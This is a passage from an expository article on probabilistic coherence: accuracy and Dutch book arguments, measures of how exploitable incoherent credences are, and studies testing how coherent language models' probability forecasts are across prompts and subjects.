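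The changes also provide a Dutch book. A bettor can trade each bet in proportion to the change in its probability, selling where the projection lowers the probability and buying where it raises it. In the rain-and-wind example, this gives the book described earlier. If the sizes of the bets equal the changes, the same inequality about angles guarantees the bettor a profit of at least |*q* − *q*\*|². So the credences that allow a sure profit are exactly those that allow a sure improvement in accuracy.

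Coherent credences are never dominated because squared error is *strictly proper*, meaning that anyone with a coherent set of credences expects that set to score better than any other. For example, someone whose credence in a proposition is 0.6 expects a squared error of 0.24 from saying 0.6, and 0.2425 from saying 0.65. If another set of credences scored better in every outcome, it would also score better on average by that person's own probabilities, which strict propriety rules out.

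### The choice of score

Squared error is only one way to measure distance from the truth. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved the result for every continuous, strictly proper score that adds up the penalties for individual propositions. They replaced squared distance with the Bregman divergence, a more general measure of separation that obeys a similar inequality for projections. One such score is the logarithmic score, where the penalty for giving probability *p* to something true is −ln *p*. It penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than squared error does, but it also gives 0.55 and 0.45 a lower total penalty than 0.6 and 0.5 in either weather. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that even the assumption that penalties are added up is stronger than the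 result needs.

Strict propriety is harder to give up. Suppose we add the errors without squaring them. The forecast of 0.6 and 0.5 then has a total error of 0.9 if it rains and 1.1 if it stays dry, and so does the forecast of 0.55 and 0.45. Any pair of probabilities for rain and no rain has errors that add up to 2 across the two outcomes, so no pair can dominate another, and the argument fails.

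Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* (2002), rejects two of the axioms about measuring accuracy on which Joyce's original proof depended, and defends absolute error as a natural measure. Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), concedes that the 1998 axioms were not all well justified, but points out that incoherent credences about a fair die can have a lower absolute error than coherent ones. Someone who gives 1/6 to each face has a total absolute error of 10/6 whichever face comes up. Someone who gives 0 to every face, and so is certain that the die will land on none of them, has a total of only 1. Absolute error is a poor measure of closeness to the truth because the second person scores better every time.

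This is a strong reply to the absolute error, but we still need a reason to consider only scores that support coherence. Joyce offers a theorem with weaker premises than strict propriety. For a set of propositions of which exactly one is true, it requires a finite, continuous score that improves whenever credences move closer to the truth. It also requires that no rival set of credences match or beat a coherent set in every outcome. Joyce defends this last requirement by arguing that, for any coherent set, someone could learn that its numbers are the objective chances and would then be right to adopt them. Accepting the requirement doesn't by itself commit anyone to the conclusion, since a person can think that coherent credences are always permissible without thinking that incoherent ones never are. But the argument relies mainly on this requirement, and someone who doubts that known chances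 should fix credences has little reason to accept it.

### Knowing that something is better

Aaron Bronfman has questioned whether domination shows a fault if different reasonable scores favour different replacements for the incoherent credences. Joyce illustrates the worry with two theories of well-being. On one, a Bostonian would be better off in Sydney but worse off in Coober Pedy. On the other, the reverse is true. Both theories imply that somewhere in Australia is better than Boston, but neither place is better on both theories. Similarly, there might be no single coherent set of credences that beats an incoherent set on every reasonable score.

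Joyce replies that Bronfman's problem disappears if one score is correct in each context, even if we don't know which. He also thinks it is already a defect to hold credences when you know that some alternative is sure to score better. The practical version of the problem is smaller for researchers who have chosen a score and a finite event set, because they can calculate the projection. This can become very hard with many propositions.

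A set of credences that scores better may also fit the evidence less well. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson consider a trick coin with a known 0.7 chance of landing heads. Someone has a credence of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Any set that dominates this one must change the 0.7, which matches the evidence, because changing only the credence in tails improves the score in one outcome and worsens it in the other.

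| Probabilities for heads and tails | Summed squared error if heads | Summed squared error if tails | Average at a 0.7 chance of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 | 0.465 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.42 |

The obvious correction is 0.7 and 0.3, which is riskier than the projection but has the lowest average error at the known chance. Joyce accepts that the person should not move to a dominating set. He remarks that saying Hitler was worse than Franco in every respect is not praising Franco. On this view, domination shows that something is wrong with the credences, and the person has to go back to the evidence to find out what.

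This reply seems right. But Pettigrew (2015) starts the argument from the claim that only accuracy matters, and the reply is hard to combine with that claim unless accuracy can also explain why known chances deserve such respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a partial solution, which is to compare average scores under every chance distribution that the evidence allows, rather than scores in every outcome. If the evidence allows only a 0.7 chance of heads, then credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.3 in tails have a better average score than any alternative. But this rule assumes, without explaining why, that people should defer to the chances.

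The argument also works only if the credences don't influence the facts. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a mind-reader controls whether *X* is true. If your credences are exactly 0.8 in *X* and 0.1 in its negation, the mind-reader makes *X* true, and your summed squared error is 0.05. If you hold any other credences, the mind-reader makes *X* false when your credence in it is above 0.5 and true otherwise, so any coherent pair has an error of at least 0.5. Joyce and Pettigrew both accept that incoherence is rational here. Forecasts that people act on can also affect what happens, though in less contrived ways.

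### How bad is the fault?

The betting and accuracy standards rule out the same credences but can rank them differently by how bad they are. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy 2026), a study of language models, restates the known result that if the sizes of the bets must add up to 1, the largest guaranteed profit equals the smallest margin within which we can adjust every credence to reach coherence. For our forecaster, this is 0.05. Under squared error, the guaranteed improvement from projecting onto the coherent credences depends instead on the sum of the squared changes.

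Suppose two forecasters each give probabilities for rain and no rain on ten days. One gives 0.6 and 0.5 on the first day and 0.5 and 0.5 on the others. The other gives 0.54 and 0.5 every day. The first forecaster is more exploitable (0.05 against 0.02) because a bettor can put the whole stake on the worst day. But moving to the nearest coherent probabilities reduces the first forecaster's summed squared error by only 0.005, and the second's by 0.008, because the second's small faults add up over ten days.

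Becoming less exploitable doesn't always make a forecast more accurate either. If our forecaster moved from 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.15, exploitability would fall by half, but the error on a dry day would rise from 0.61 to about 1.53. De Bona and Staffel show in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* that suitable measures of incoherence and inaccuracy are compatible but not equivalent, and that some ways of becoming less incoherent, such as moving straight towards the projection, do guarantee greater accuracy.

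Exploitability is not even a reliable measure of practical harm. Konek (2022), in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, imagines Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads and has a credence of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. He can choose an option that pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, or one that loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. Using his credence in heads, he rightly chooses the second, which is worth 4.6 on average. If he moves both credences towards 0.5, he becomes steadily less exploitable, but once his credence in heads passes 1/3 he switches to the first option, which is worth 3.8 on average. Konek argues that strictly proper scores are better measures of how well credences guide action, so even practical considerations can favour measuring incoherence by these scores rather than by guaranteed losses.

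Scoring also lets us compare incoherence with other faults. If it rains one day in ten, moving to credences of 0.55 in rain and 0.45 in no rain would lower our forecaster's average summed squared error only from 0.59 to 0.585, whereas moving to 0.1 and 0.9 would lower it to 0.18. Almost all of the avoidable error comes from not knowing the climate. Incoherence adds little, but we can calculate how much without observing any weather.

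### Scoring an AI system

Scoring a language model's credences for accuracy requires fewer assumptions about the model than the betting argument does. The model needs no money or preferences. Because domination compares scores outcome by outcome, nobody has to decide how the model would turn incoherent credences into prices, which was the source of Hedden's objection. Joyce regards scores as tools that third parties use to evaluate beliefs, and denies that believers choose their credences to minimise a penalty. A researcher evaluating a model is a third party in this sense.

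The argument assumes that the numbers are estimates of truth, but Dragonevskiy describes a case in which they would not be. Two authors, who have written equal amounts, disagree about a claim, and a model learns to predict their writing perfectly. If a prompt's style makes it 80 percent likely that the author who accepts the claim is writing, the model gives the claim a probability of 0.8. If the prompt is in the other author's style, it might give 0.2. Both numbers can be excellent predictions of the next text, and scoring them against the truth of the claim would measure something the model's training never rewarded.

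Someone who uses the model's answers as forecasts can still complain about them. If the model gives 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to no rain, the user will do better with 0.55 and 0.45 whatever the weather, and whether or not the model believes anything. The answers are therefore faulty for the user's purpose. To say that the model's beliefs are at fault, we would also have to show that its answers express credences.

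## How is the degree of exploitability measured?

A researcher who tests a model for incoherence needs to know how much of it there is, whether the fault is in the model's beliefs or only in its answers. De Finetti's theorem only separates coherent forecasters from incoherent ones, and almost every real forecaster is incoherent. Suppose one of three horses must win a race, and someone who thinks them equally likely to win rounds each probability to 0.33. The probabilities add up to 0.99, so a bettor can buy all three bets for 0.99 and collect 1. Language models also vary from one run to the next. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, point out that an election model shouldn't be discarded just because it gives a candidate 48 percent on one run and 50 percent on another. A yes-or-no test would put that model in the same class as one that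 gave 90 percent to each of two rivals.

The size of the guaranteed profit is the obvious measure of exploitability, but it is usable only if something limits the profit. A bettor who gains 0.10 by selling our rain forecaster one bet on rain and one on no rain will gain 100 by selling a thousand of each. To limit the profit, a researcher must either limit the bets or let the prices move as the bettor trades.

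### The largest profit per unit staked

Andrews and Andrews and Sarkar limit the total stake. The stake of a bet is the amount it pays if the proposition is true, and it counts the same whether the bettor buys the bet or sells it. Exploitability is then the largest value, over all choices of bets *b*, of

min over outcomes *j* of Σᵢ *bᵢ*(*Mᵢⱼ* − *pᵢ*), subject to Σᵢ |*bᵢ*| ≤ 1.

Here *pᵢ* is the stated probability of proposition *i*, and *Mᵢⱼ* is 1 if that proposition is true in outcome *j* and 0 if it is false. The sum is the bettor's total payoff in outcome *j*. The bettor chooses the set of bets with the highest payoff in its worst outcome.

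This is a *linear program*, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. We call the guaranteed profit *g*, require the payoff in every outcome to be at least *g*, and make *g* as large as possible. To remove the absolute values, we treat the amounts bought and sold of each bet as separate non-negative quantities. Against our rain forecaster, the best choice is to sell half a bet on rain and half a bet on no rain, for a profit of 0.05.

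In Andrews and Sarkar's share-return example, the model answered fourteen questions, but the best book uses only the three answers given earlier: 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two adjacent ranges and 0.8167 for the two combined. The bettor buys a third of a bet on each narrow range for a total of 0.2611, sells a third of a bet on the wide range for 0.2722, and keeps about 0.0111 whatever the share's return. This is a profit per unit staked, not a return on investment, because the bettor takes in more than they pay out at the start.

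The largest profit also equals the smallest *d* for which we can make the stated probabilities coherent by changing each by at most *d*. In the share example, we can restore coherence by raising the probabilities of the narrow ranges to about 0.4111 and 0.3944 and lowering that of the wide range to about 0.8056, so none changes by more than about 0.0111. *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (De Bona and Finger, 2015) shows that measures based on Dutch books and measures based on distance coincide in this way.

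One half of the proof shows that the bettor's guaranteed gain is at most *d*. Suppose a coherent set of probabilities *q* has each *qᵢ* within *d* of the stated probability *pᵢ*. Averaged over outcomes with the weights behind *q*, a bet of size *bᵢ* earns *bᵢ*(*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*), which is at most |*bᵢ*|*d*. The stakes |*bᵢ*| add up to at most 1, so the bettor's average gain is at most *d*, and a guaranteed gain cannot exceed the average.

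The other half uses a game in which the bettor names the bets and an opponent then chooses the probabilities of the outcomes to make the bettor's average gain as small as possible. The opponent's best choice is to put all the probability on the bettor's worst outcome, so the bettor gets exactly the guaranteed profit. Because the payoff is linear in both players' choices, the minimax theorem applies, and the result is the same if the opponent chooses first. In that case, the opponent chooses a coherent set of probabilities *q*, and the bettor's best reply is to put the whole stake on the proposition where *q* and the stated probabilities differ most, which earns that difference on average. The opponent therefore chooses the *q* whose largest difference from the stated probabilities is smallest, and that difference is *d*.

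This result limits how much incoherence rounding can produce. Rounding to four decimal places moves a probability by at most 0.00005, so a coherent forecaster who rounds this way can't score more than that. Rounding to whole percentages allows a score of up to 0.005, and the forecaster with the three horses is within that limit at 0.0033. A researcher can ignore scores below these limits.

A drawback of the measure is that it gives a low score to a conflict that takes many bets to exploit, because the bettor has to divide the stake among the bets. Suppose exactly one of ten candidates will win, and a forecaster gives each of them a probability of 0.11. The probabilities add up to 1.10, as our rain forecaster's do, but exploitability is 0.01, compared with 0.05 for the rain forecaster.

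When a forecaster's answers vary at random, errors in opposite directions do not cancel out in the average score, because exploitability is never negative. Suppose a forecaster always gives 0.5 to no rain but switches at random between 0.45 and 0.55 for rain. Each pair of answers scores 0.025, yet the average answers are 0.5 and 0.5, which score zero. In general, averaging the answers before computing exploitability never gives a higher result than averaging the scores. A researcher interested in the answers a user would get should score each run separately, as Andrews and Sarkar do in most of their tests. A researcher looking for a stable opinion behind the answers should average them first.

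### Letting the prices move

Paleka and colleagues avoid unlimited profits by treating the model's probabilities as the opening prices of a *logarithmic market maker*, a kind of automated dealer, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, that raises the price of a bet as people buy it. A trader who moves the price of a proposition from *p* to *p*′ earns ln *p*′ − ln *p* if the proposition is true, and ln(1 − *p*′) − ln(1 − *p*) if it is false. The *arbitrage metric* is the largest total profit that a trader can guarantee by choosing where to move the prices. It is finite in ordinary cases because each trade reduces the profit still available.

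For a claim with probability *a* and its negation with probability *c*, the best new prices are coherent and give the same profit whether or not the claim is true. Solving for them gives a profit of

−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *c*)) + √((1 − *a*)*c*)).

If *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.6, the trader moves the prices to about 0.449 and 0.551 and gains 0.010 either way. A similar formula applies to two wordings of the same claim. If the model gives 0.7 to one and 0.4 to the other, the trader moves both prices to 0.555 and gains 0.095. For most other rules, Paleka and colleagues compute the profit numerically.

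The trader's profit on each proposition equals the improvement in logarithmic score from the old price to the new one. The arbitrage metric is therefore the largest gain in accuracy, by that score, that someone could guarantee without knowing the outcome. It measures how badly the model's answers are dominated, whereas Andrews and Sarkar's measure is the largest adjustment needed to make them coherent.

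Paleka and colleagues also offer a *frequentist metric*, which asks whether random error could explain a conflict. They imagine a forecaster who simulates the world *n* times for each question and reports the fraction of simulations in which the event happens. Even if the simulations are perfect, the reports will be slightly off, with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* for an event of probability *p*. For a claim and its negation, the metric is

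|*a* + *c* − 1| / √(*a*(1 − *a*) + *c*(1 − *c*) + 0.001),

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero when the forecaster is certain. Paleka and colleagues count a violation when the result exceeds 0.129. This corresponds to a 99 percent confidence test with 400 simulations, but they did not estimate the 400 from the behaviour of any model. They chose their settings so that this test would draw the line in about the same place as a profit of 0.01 does on the arbitrage metric. The 99 percent therefore describes the imaginary simulator, and a real model's answers might be much noisier or much steadier.

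The measures disagree about which conflicts are serious:

| Probabilities for a claim and its negation | Profit per unit staked | Arbitrage metric | Frequentist metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.303 |

The second and third pairs each have a total that differs from 1 by 0.10, so they get the same score under the linear measure. Paleka and colleagues consider this counter-intuitive for many uses. The two answers in the second pair imply a probability of 0.5 or 0.6 for the negation. In the third pair, they imply 0.11 or 0.01, so someone pricing insurance against the negation would charge eleven times as much on one answer as on the other. But for a single bet with a fixed payout, a price that is wrong by 0.10 costs the same amount anywhere on the scale, so the linear measure is the natural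 one.

The last two pairs get different scores because of the logarithm. Prices would still move if the market maker used squared error instead, but both pairs would then give a guaranteed profit of 0.005. The logarithm also means that the arbitrage metric has no upper limit. A model that is certain of both a claim and its negation has an infinite score, compared with 0.5 under the linear measure, so a few such answers can dominate an average.

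The arbitrage metric gives little weight to small conflicts, however. From the second pair to the first, the gap shrinks by a factor of ten, but the arbitrage metric shrinks by a factor of about a hundred. An average of the arbitrage metric therefore mostly reflects large conflicts, while an average of the linear measure gives more weight to small, widespread ones.

### Other ways of limiting the bets

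Philosophers and statisticians took up the problem well before anyone tested language models, since people's credences are incoherent too. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, treat each bet as an investment. Each side puts into escrow the amount it could lose, and the rate of incoherence is the sure loss divided by the escrow. The answer depends on whose escrow we use. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, distinguish six versions, which limit the forecaster's possible losses, the bettor's possible losses or the stakes, and apply the limit either to the sum over all the bets or to the largest one. Our rain forecaster, who gives 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to no rain, gets a different score on each:

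| Quantity limited to 1 | Sum over all bets | Largest single bet |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Amount the forecaster could lose | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Amount the bettor could lose | 0.11 | 0.20 |

The first entry is Andrews and Sarkar's measure. De Bona and Staffel prefer the one beside it, which limits the stake of each bet separately. Their preferred measure equals the smallest *total* adjustment that would make the credences coherent. If the sum of the stakes is limited instead, the measure equals the smallest possible size of the *largest* single adjustment. Computer scientists have also developed measures of this kind. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) measures how far the numbers in a database of probabilistic rules would have to move up or down to become consistent.

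De Bona and Staffel's main objection to limiting the sum of the stakes is that the score then reflects only the worst conflict. If someone gives zero credence to a tautology, nothing else they believe can affect their score. The choice of limit can also reverse a ranking. In the previous section, where we limited the sum, the forecaster with one bad day was more exploitable than the one with a small fault on each of ten days. When we limit each stake separately, the second forecaster is more exploitable, with a score of 0.40 against 0.10, because the bettor can now bet the full stake on all ten days.

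Andrews and Sarkar's procedure partly meets this objection, because it solves a separate program for each share and date and averages the results. Only the worst conflict within each set of questions counts, but a model that is slightly incoherent everywhere still gets a higher average than one that is slightly incoherent once.

De Bona and Staffel also reject the limits based on escrow, because these handle certainties badly. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.99 in a tautology. A bettor buys a bet on it from the forecaster for 0.99 and collects 1, so the forecaster loses 0.01. That is also the most the forecaster could lose on the bet, so the loss is 100 percent of the escrow. A forecaster with a credence of 0.01 in the tautology also loses 100 percent of the escrow.

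For forecasts that change as data arrive, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, measure the sure loss as a fraction of the forecaster's initial wealth. The largest such fraction is *D*/(1 + *D*), where *D* is the distance between the current forecast and the forecast the model expects to make later. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.6 now but expects to give it 0.5 after seeing more data has a sure loss of at most 0.1/1.1, or about 9 percent. The paper also defines an *incoherence ratio*, which divides a squared distance between the two forecasts by the variance of the changes that new data bring. This ratio can be used to compare models whose forecasts move by very different amounts.

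None of these ways of limiting the bets is uniquely correct, and in all six versions in the table a score of zero means coherence. The choice matters when two incoherent models are close, or when one has a few large conflicts and the other has many small ones. A ranking that stays the same when the measure changes is better evidence than one that depends on a particular limit.

### Scores depend on the questions

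A forecaster who gives probabilities of 0.7 to rain and 0.6 to wind has given coherent answers, so exploitability is zero. If we also ask for the probability of both and the answer is 0.2, exploitability rises to 0.033. If we then ask for the probability of no rain and the answer is 0.5, it rises to 0.1. The forecaster hasn't changed any answers, so the increases come from our questions revealing more conflicts between them.

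Additional questions can never lower the score, since every earlier book is still available. They don't have to raise it either, because, as De Bona and Staffel note, someone with incoherent credences can always add a new one without becoming more incoherent by choosing a value that fits the nearest coherent set. In the example, the nearest coherent set gives rain a credence of about 0.667, so an answer of 0.333 for no rain would have left exploitability at 0.033.

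We can therefore compare two models only if they have answered the same questions. A low score on a short list may just mean that the list had few logical connections. Even combining two lists of unrelated questions can give a score above the average of their separate scores, because the combined score is the larger of the two. If a model scores 0.02 on questions about one share and zero on questions about another, the average is 0.01, but putting both lists into a single program gives 0.02.

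Exploitability depends on how the questions are connected as well as how many there are. To separate the two, Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight events that all contained the same four events about one share. In some sets, the other four events broke one of these down completely into combinations with a second share's return. In the rest, the other four were parts of different events, so none of the breakdowns was complete. Sets with a complete breakdown impose one more equation on the answers, and the model was more exploitable on them.

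### Complete measures and selected rules

Andrews points out that if the linear program returns zero, no further test of the same answers could show them to be incoherent. Paleka and colleagues instead test ten selected rules, each on its own small group of questions. These include the rule for negations, the product rule for conditional probabilities, the rule that two wordings of a claim must get the same probability, and the rule that a claim must be no more probable than anything it implies.

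A forecaster can satisfy several such rules without having sensible opinions. As Paleka and colleagues note, someone who answers 0.5 to everything satisfies the rules for negation and rewording, and the rule that the probability of *P* must be a weighted average of its probabilities given *Q* and given not-*Q*. This forecaster would fail the product rule, because 0.5 times 0.5 is not 0.5.

Testing only a few propositions at a time misses other conflicts. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 each to rain, wind and fog, and zero to any two of them occurring together. The probabilities for any two events are consistent with the zero for their combination, since one could occur half the time and the other the rest. But three events that never overlap can't each have a probability of 0.5. A bettor can sell bets on the three events for 1.50, buy bets on the three combinations for nothing, and never pay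 out more than 1 on balance. The full program gives an exploitability of 0.083, while every test of two events and their combination gives zero.

Dragonevskiy proves the general version of this result. If a bettor may combine bets on at most *k* propositions, and only in patterns that match a given list of logical rules, the largest guaranteed profit can rise as *k* increases but never exceeds the largest guaranteed profit without those restrictions. A test restricted in this way can therefore show that answers are incoherent, but answers that pass it may still be incoherent.

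The ten rules cover conditional probabilities, which Andrews and Sarkar's event sets leave out. Linear programs can also cover them. De Bona and Staffel include a conditional credence *q* in *A* given *E* by measuring the difference between the probability of *A* and *E* both occurring and *q* times the probability of *E*. The program can include that difference because it is linear in the weights on the outcomes. For the forecaster who gave 0.5 to a storm, 0.8 to a delay given a storm, and 0.5 to a storm and a delay together, the smallest total violation is 0.10.

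The greater obstacle is that a complete measure needs a list of every possible outcome. Ten logically unrelated yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and thirty have over a billion, so the full calculation quickly becomes impractical. The researcher also has to know how all the propositions are related. Andrews and Sarkar know these relations because they build their events from four ranges of returns. Paleka and colleagues wanted questions about politics, science and economics, so they had a language model write the combined questions and used another model call to reject groups with faulty logic. Any mistake this check misses will look like incoherence in the forecaster, and the logic of two or three questions is easier to check than the logic of a long list.

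## How incoherent are language models' forecasts and stated confidences?

In an early study, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) checked models' judgments against identities that every probability function obeys. The judgments departed from these identities systematically, in ways similar to people's. When a model gave the same judgment repeatedly, its answers varied most in the middle of the scale and least near 0 and 1, as people's do.

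In December 2024, Paleka and colleagues applied their ten rules to models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. They counted a failure when a conflict was at least as serious as assigning a probability of 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. On questions taken from forecasting websites, o1-mini failed 58 percent of the negation checks and 56 percent of the rewording checks. It failed only 27 percent of the checks that a claim is no more probable than something it implies, but that rule is easier to satisfy by luck because it sets a limit rather than an exact value. Much stronger models now exist, so these failure rates are not a guide to current systems.

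### Forecasts of share returns

Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen newer models in 2026. They chose fifty trading dates from the second half of 2025 and two shares for each date, for 100 combinations in total. They divided the next day's return into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation on either side. These ranges can form fourteen events, excluding the impossible and certain ones, which make seven pairs of an event and its negation. Each model answered a question about each event in a separate context. They collected 365,100 answers, including those from the variations described below.

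The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. A bettor could guarantee an average profit of 0.002 per unit staked against it, compared with 0.199 against the least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2. This profit equals the largest adjustment to any one probability needed to restore coherence, so the average adjustment was about 20 percentage points for Mistral Small 3.2 and about a fifth of a point for GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence varied across the 100 combinations. The profit was at least 0.001 for 48 of them and at least 0.01 for six, far more than rounding could produce.

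Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all fell between these extremes. None of these newer and more capable models was as coherent as GPT-OSS-120B, so general ability does not guarantee coherence. Sampling chance does not explain the differences, since 101 of the 105 comparisons between pairs of models were statistically clear. But Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default reasoning setting, so the models may not have done the same amount of reasoning. Some of the newer models may also have seen the actual returns in training. That could only have made them more coherent, because a model that has memorized the outcomes and answers 0 or 1 accordingly is perfectly coherent.

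The remaining experiments used GPT-OSS-120B. In one, the model saw the history of two shares and answered fourteen questions about each, plus sixteen about combinations, such as both shares falling sharply. Adding the sixteen joint questions raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the model's entire score on the basic test. Adding questions that linked returns on different days also raised it. Even when the number of questions was held at eight, sets with a complete breakdown of one event scored higher, by about 0.001 for two shares and 0.002 for two days, so the number of questions does not explain all of the increase. For questions about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, the average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, roughly four times the figure for the next day.

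### Sensitivity to the prompt

Small changes to the prompt affected coherence more than most of these changes to the questions. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven short notes from the person requesting the forecast. Most of the notes made the answers significantly less coherent, and the worst raised the average profit about tenfold. The two notes with the largest effects were a remark that the person felt optimistic and an admittedly uninformed guess that "the probability is around 70%". The model also became less coherent when the person mentioned that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70 percent.

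A remark can change a forecast without making it incoherent. But the extra profit means that the optimistic note moved related answers by inconsistent amounts. If it had raised the probability of a gain and lowered that of a loss by the same amount, a bettor would have had nothing to exploit. The inconsistency could arise if the model's answers drift towards a number in the prompt, though this would not explain the coffee result. Suppose the model would normally give 0.2 to a sharp fall and 0.8 to anything else, and each answer moves a fifth of the way towards the guess of 70 percent. The answers become 0.3 and 0.78, which add up to 1.08, so a bettor can guarantee 0.04 per unit staked.

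Relevant information could also make the answers less coherent. Naming the company reduced coherence slightly, and adding a news headline about it reduced coherence much more. The model may interpret the same headline differently in each new context. Telling the model how many of the past sixty returns fell in each range improved coherence, but telling it to count them itself and start from the proportions made coherence much worse. This may be because the model had to repeat the count for every question and could make a different mistake each time.

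When the researchers put all fourteen questions in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared, and the rest was about what rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its negation together also reduced the incoherence, but pairing less closely related events increased it. The model can therefore produce consistent numbers when it sees all the questions together. But it may simply make the numbers consistent as it writes them, so this does not show that it has a coherent forecast that separate questions fail to elicit.

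Random sampling explains little of the incoherence, since 95 percent of this model's answers were the same every time. Averaging five repetitions before calculating the profit improved coherence only modestly.

### Newer models

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models in October 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The test uses the *law of total probability*, under which the probability of a claim must be the average of its probabilities in each of several cases, weighted by how probable each case is. The model has to infer the probability of each case from records in the prompt. In one example, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and each source is either careful or careless. Their track records imply a 0.258 probability that one of them, a newspaper, is careful. The probability that the plant will close is 0.114 if that newspaper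 is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability must be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate context and compared the model's direct answer with the average implied by its other answers. The comparison uses *log-odds*, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1. Near 50 percent, a log-odds gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Potash also asked some of the questions in three wordings to separate conflicts that last from those due to unstable answers, and estimated how much of the gap would remain if differences in wording averaged out.

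| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings | Variation between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

(The persistent gap is a root-mean-square figure, so a few large conflicts can make it exceed the average gap, as they do for DeepSeek V4-Pro.)

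The two best models were off by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average, which is close enough for many purposes. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap for different reasons. Averaging over several wordings would remove much of GLM's conflict, because its answers mostly varied with the wording, but Gemini's conflicts largely remained. The estimates of how much incoherence persists come from only 83 cases, though, and have wide margins of error. GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 were the only models for which Potash could be confident that some incoherence persisted.

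Longer reasoning did not make the models more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while Grok, GLM and Gemini used between 4,400 and 7,200 and were less coherent. These models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within a single model. Answers to the wording that prompted more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent.

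The direction of the errors also complicates the early finding that models make the same kinds of errors as people. People often overestimate the probability that several things are all true. On claims made up of several parts, Claude Haiku 5.5 also tended to overestimate, but Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to underestimate. Potash infers that the errors come from each model's training rather than from a shared heuristic.

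### From one subject to another

Share returns make a clean but unusual test. The model can answer fairly well by counting the sixty numbers it receives, without searching for evidence or knowing much about the world. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a more typical forecasting system, which used GPT-5.1 and searched the web for news before each answer. They took 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public datasets. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must be true, and a series of broader or narrower versions.

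The average squared gap between 1 and the sum of the probabilities for a question and its negation was 0.047, the same as if every sum were off by about 0.22 (for example, if the forecaster gave 0.61 to both). For sets of three or more alternatives, the corresponding gap was about 0.47. The forecaster did better on broader and narrower versions of a question, where the average violation was 0.019.

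A gap of 0.22 lets a bettor guarantee a profit of 0.11 per unit staked, over fifty times the average for GPT-OSS-120B on share returns. We cannot attribute this difference to the subject alone, because the models also differed. The searches may have contributed too, since the system gathered evidence separately for each question and could have used different articles for a question and its negation. In that case, each probability might be reasonable given its articles, even though the two conflict.

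Potash provides better evidence that the subject matters, having tested the same models on several kinds of problem. When the prompt stated all the probabilities and the task was simple calculation, every model was almost perfectly coherent. When the prompt used words such as "usually", Gemini 3.8 Flash had an average gap of 0.075 on diagnosing machinery faults, but 0.64 on claims made up of several linked parts. Near the middle of the scale, a gap of 0.64 is the difference between 50 and 65 percent. Testing Gemini only on machinery faults would have made it seem much more coherent than it was elsewhere.

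A score from one subject is therefore weak evidence about another, and Andrews and Sarkar don't claim that theirs carries over. We also can't tell whether their ranking of models would hold up, because their study, Potash's and Yuan's have no model in common. The finding that recurs across share prices, public events and invented records is only that models give some conflicting answers when researchers ask related questions separately.

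### Different ways to read a probability from a model

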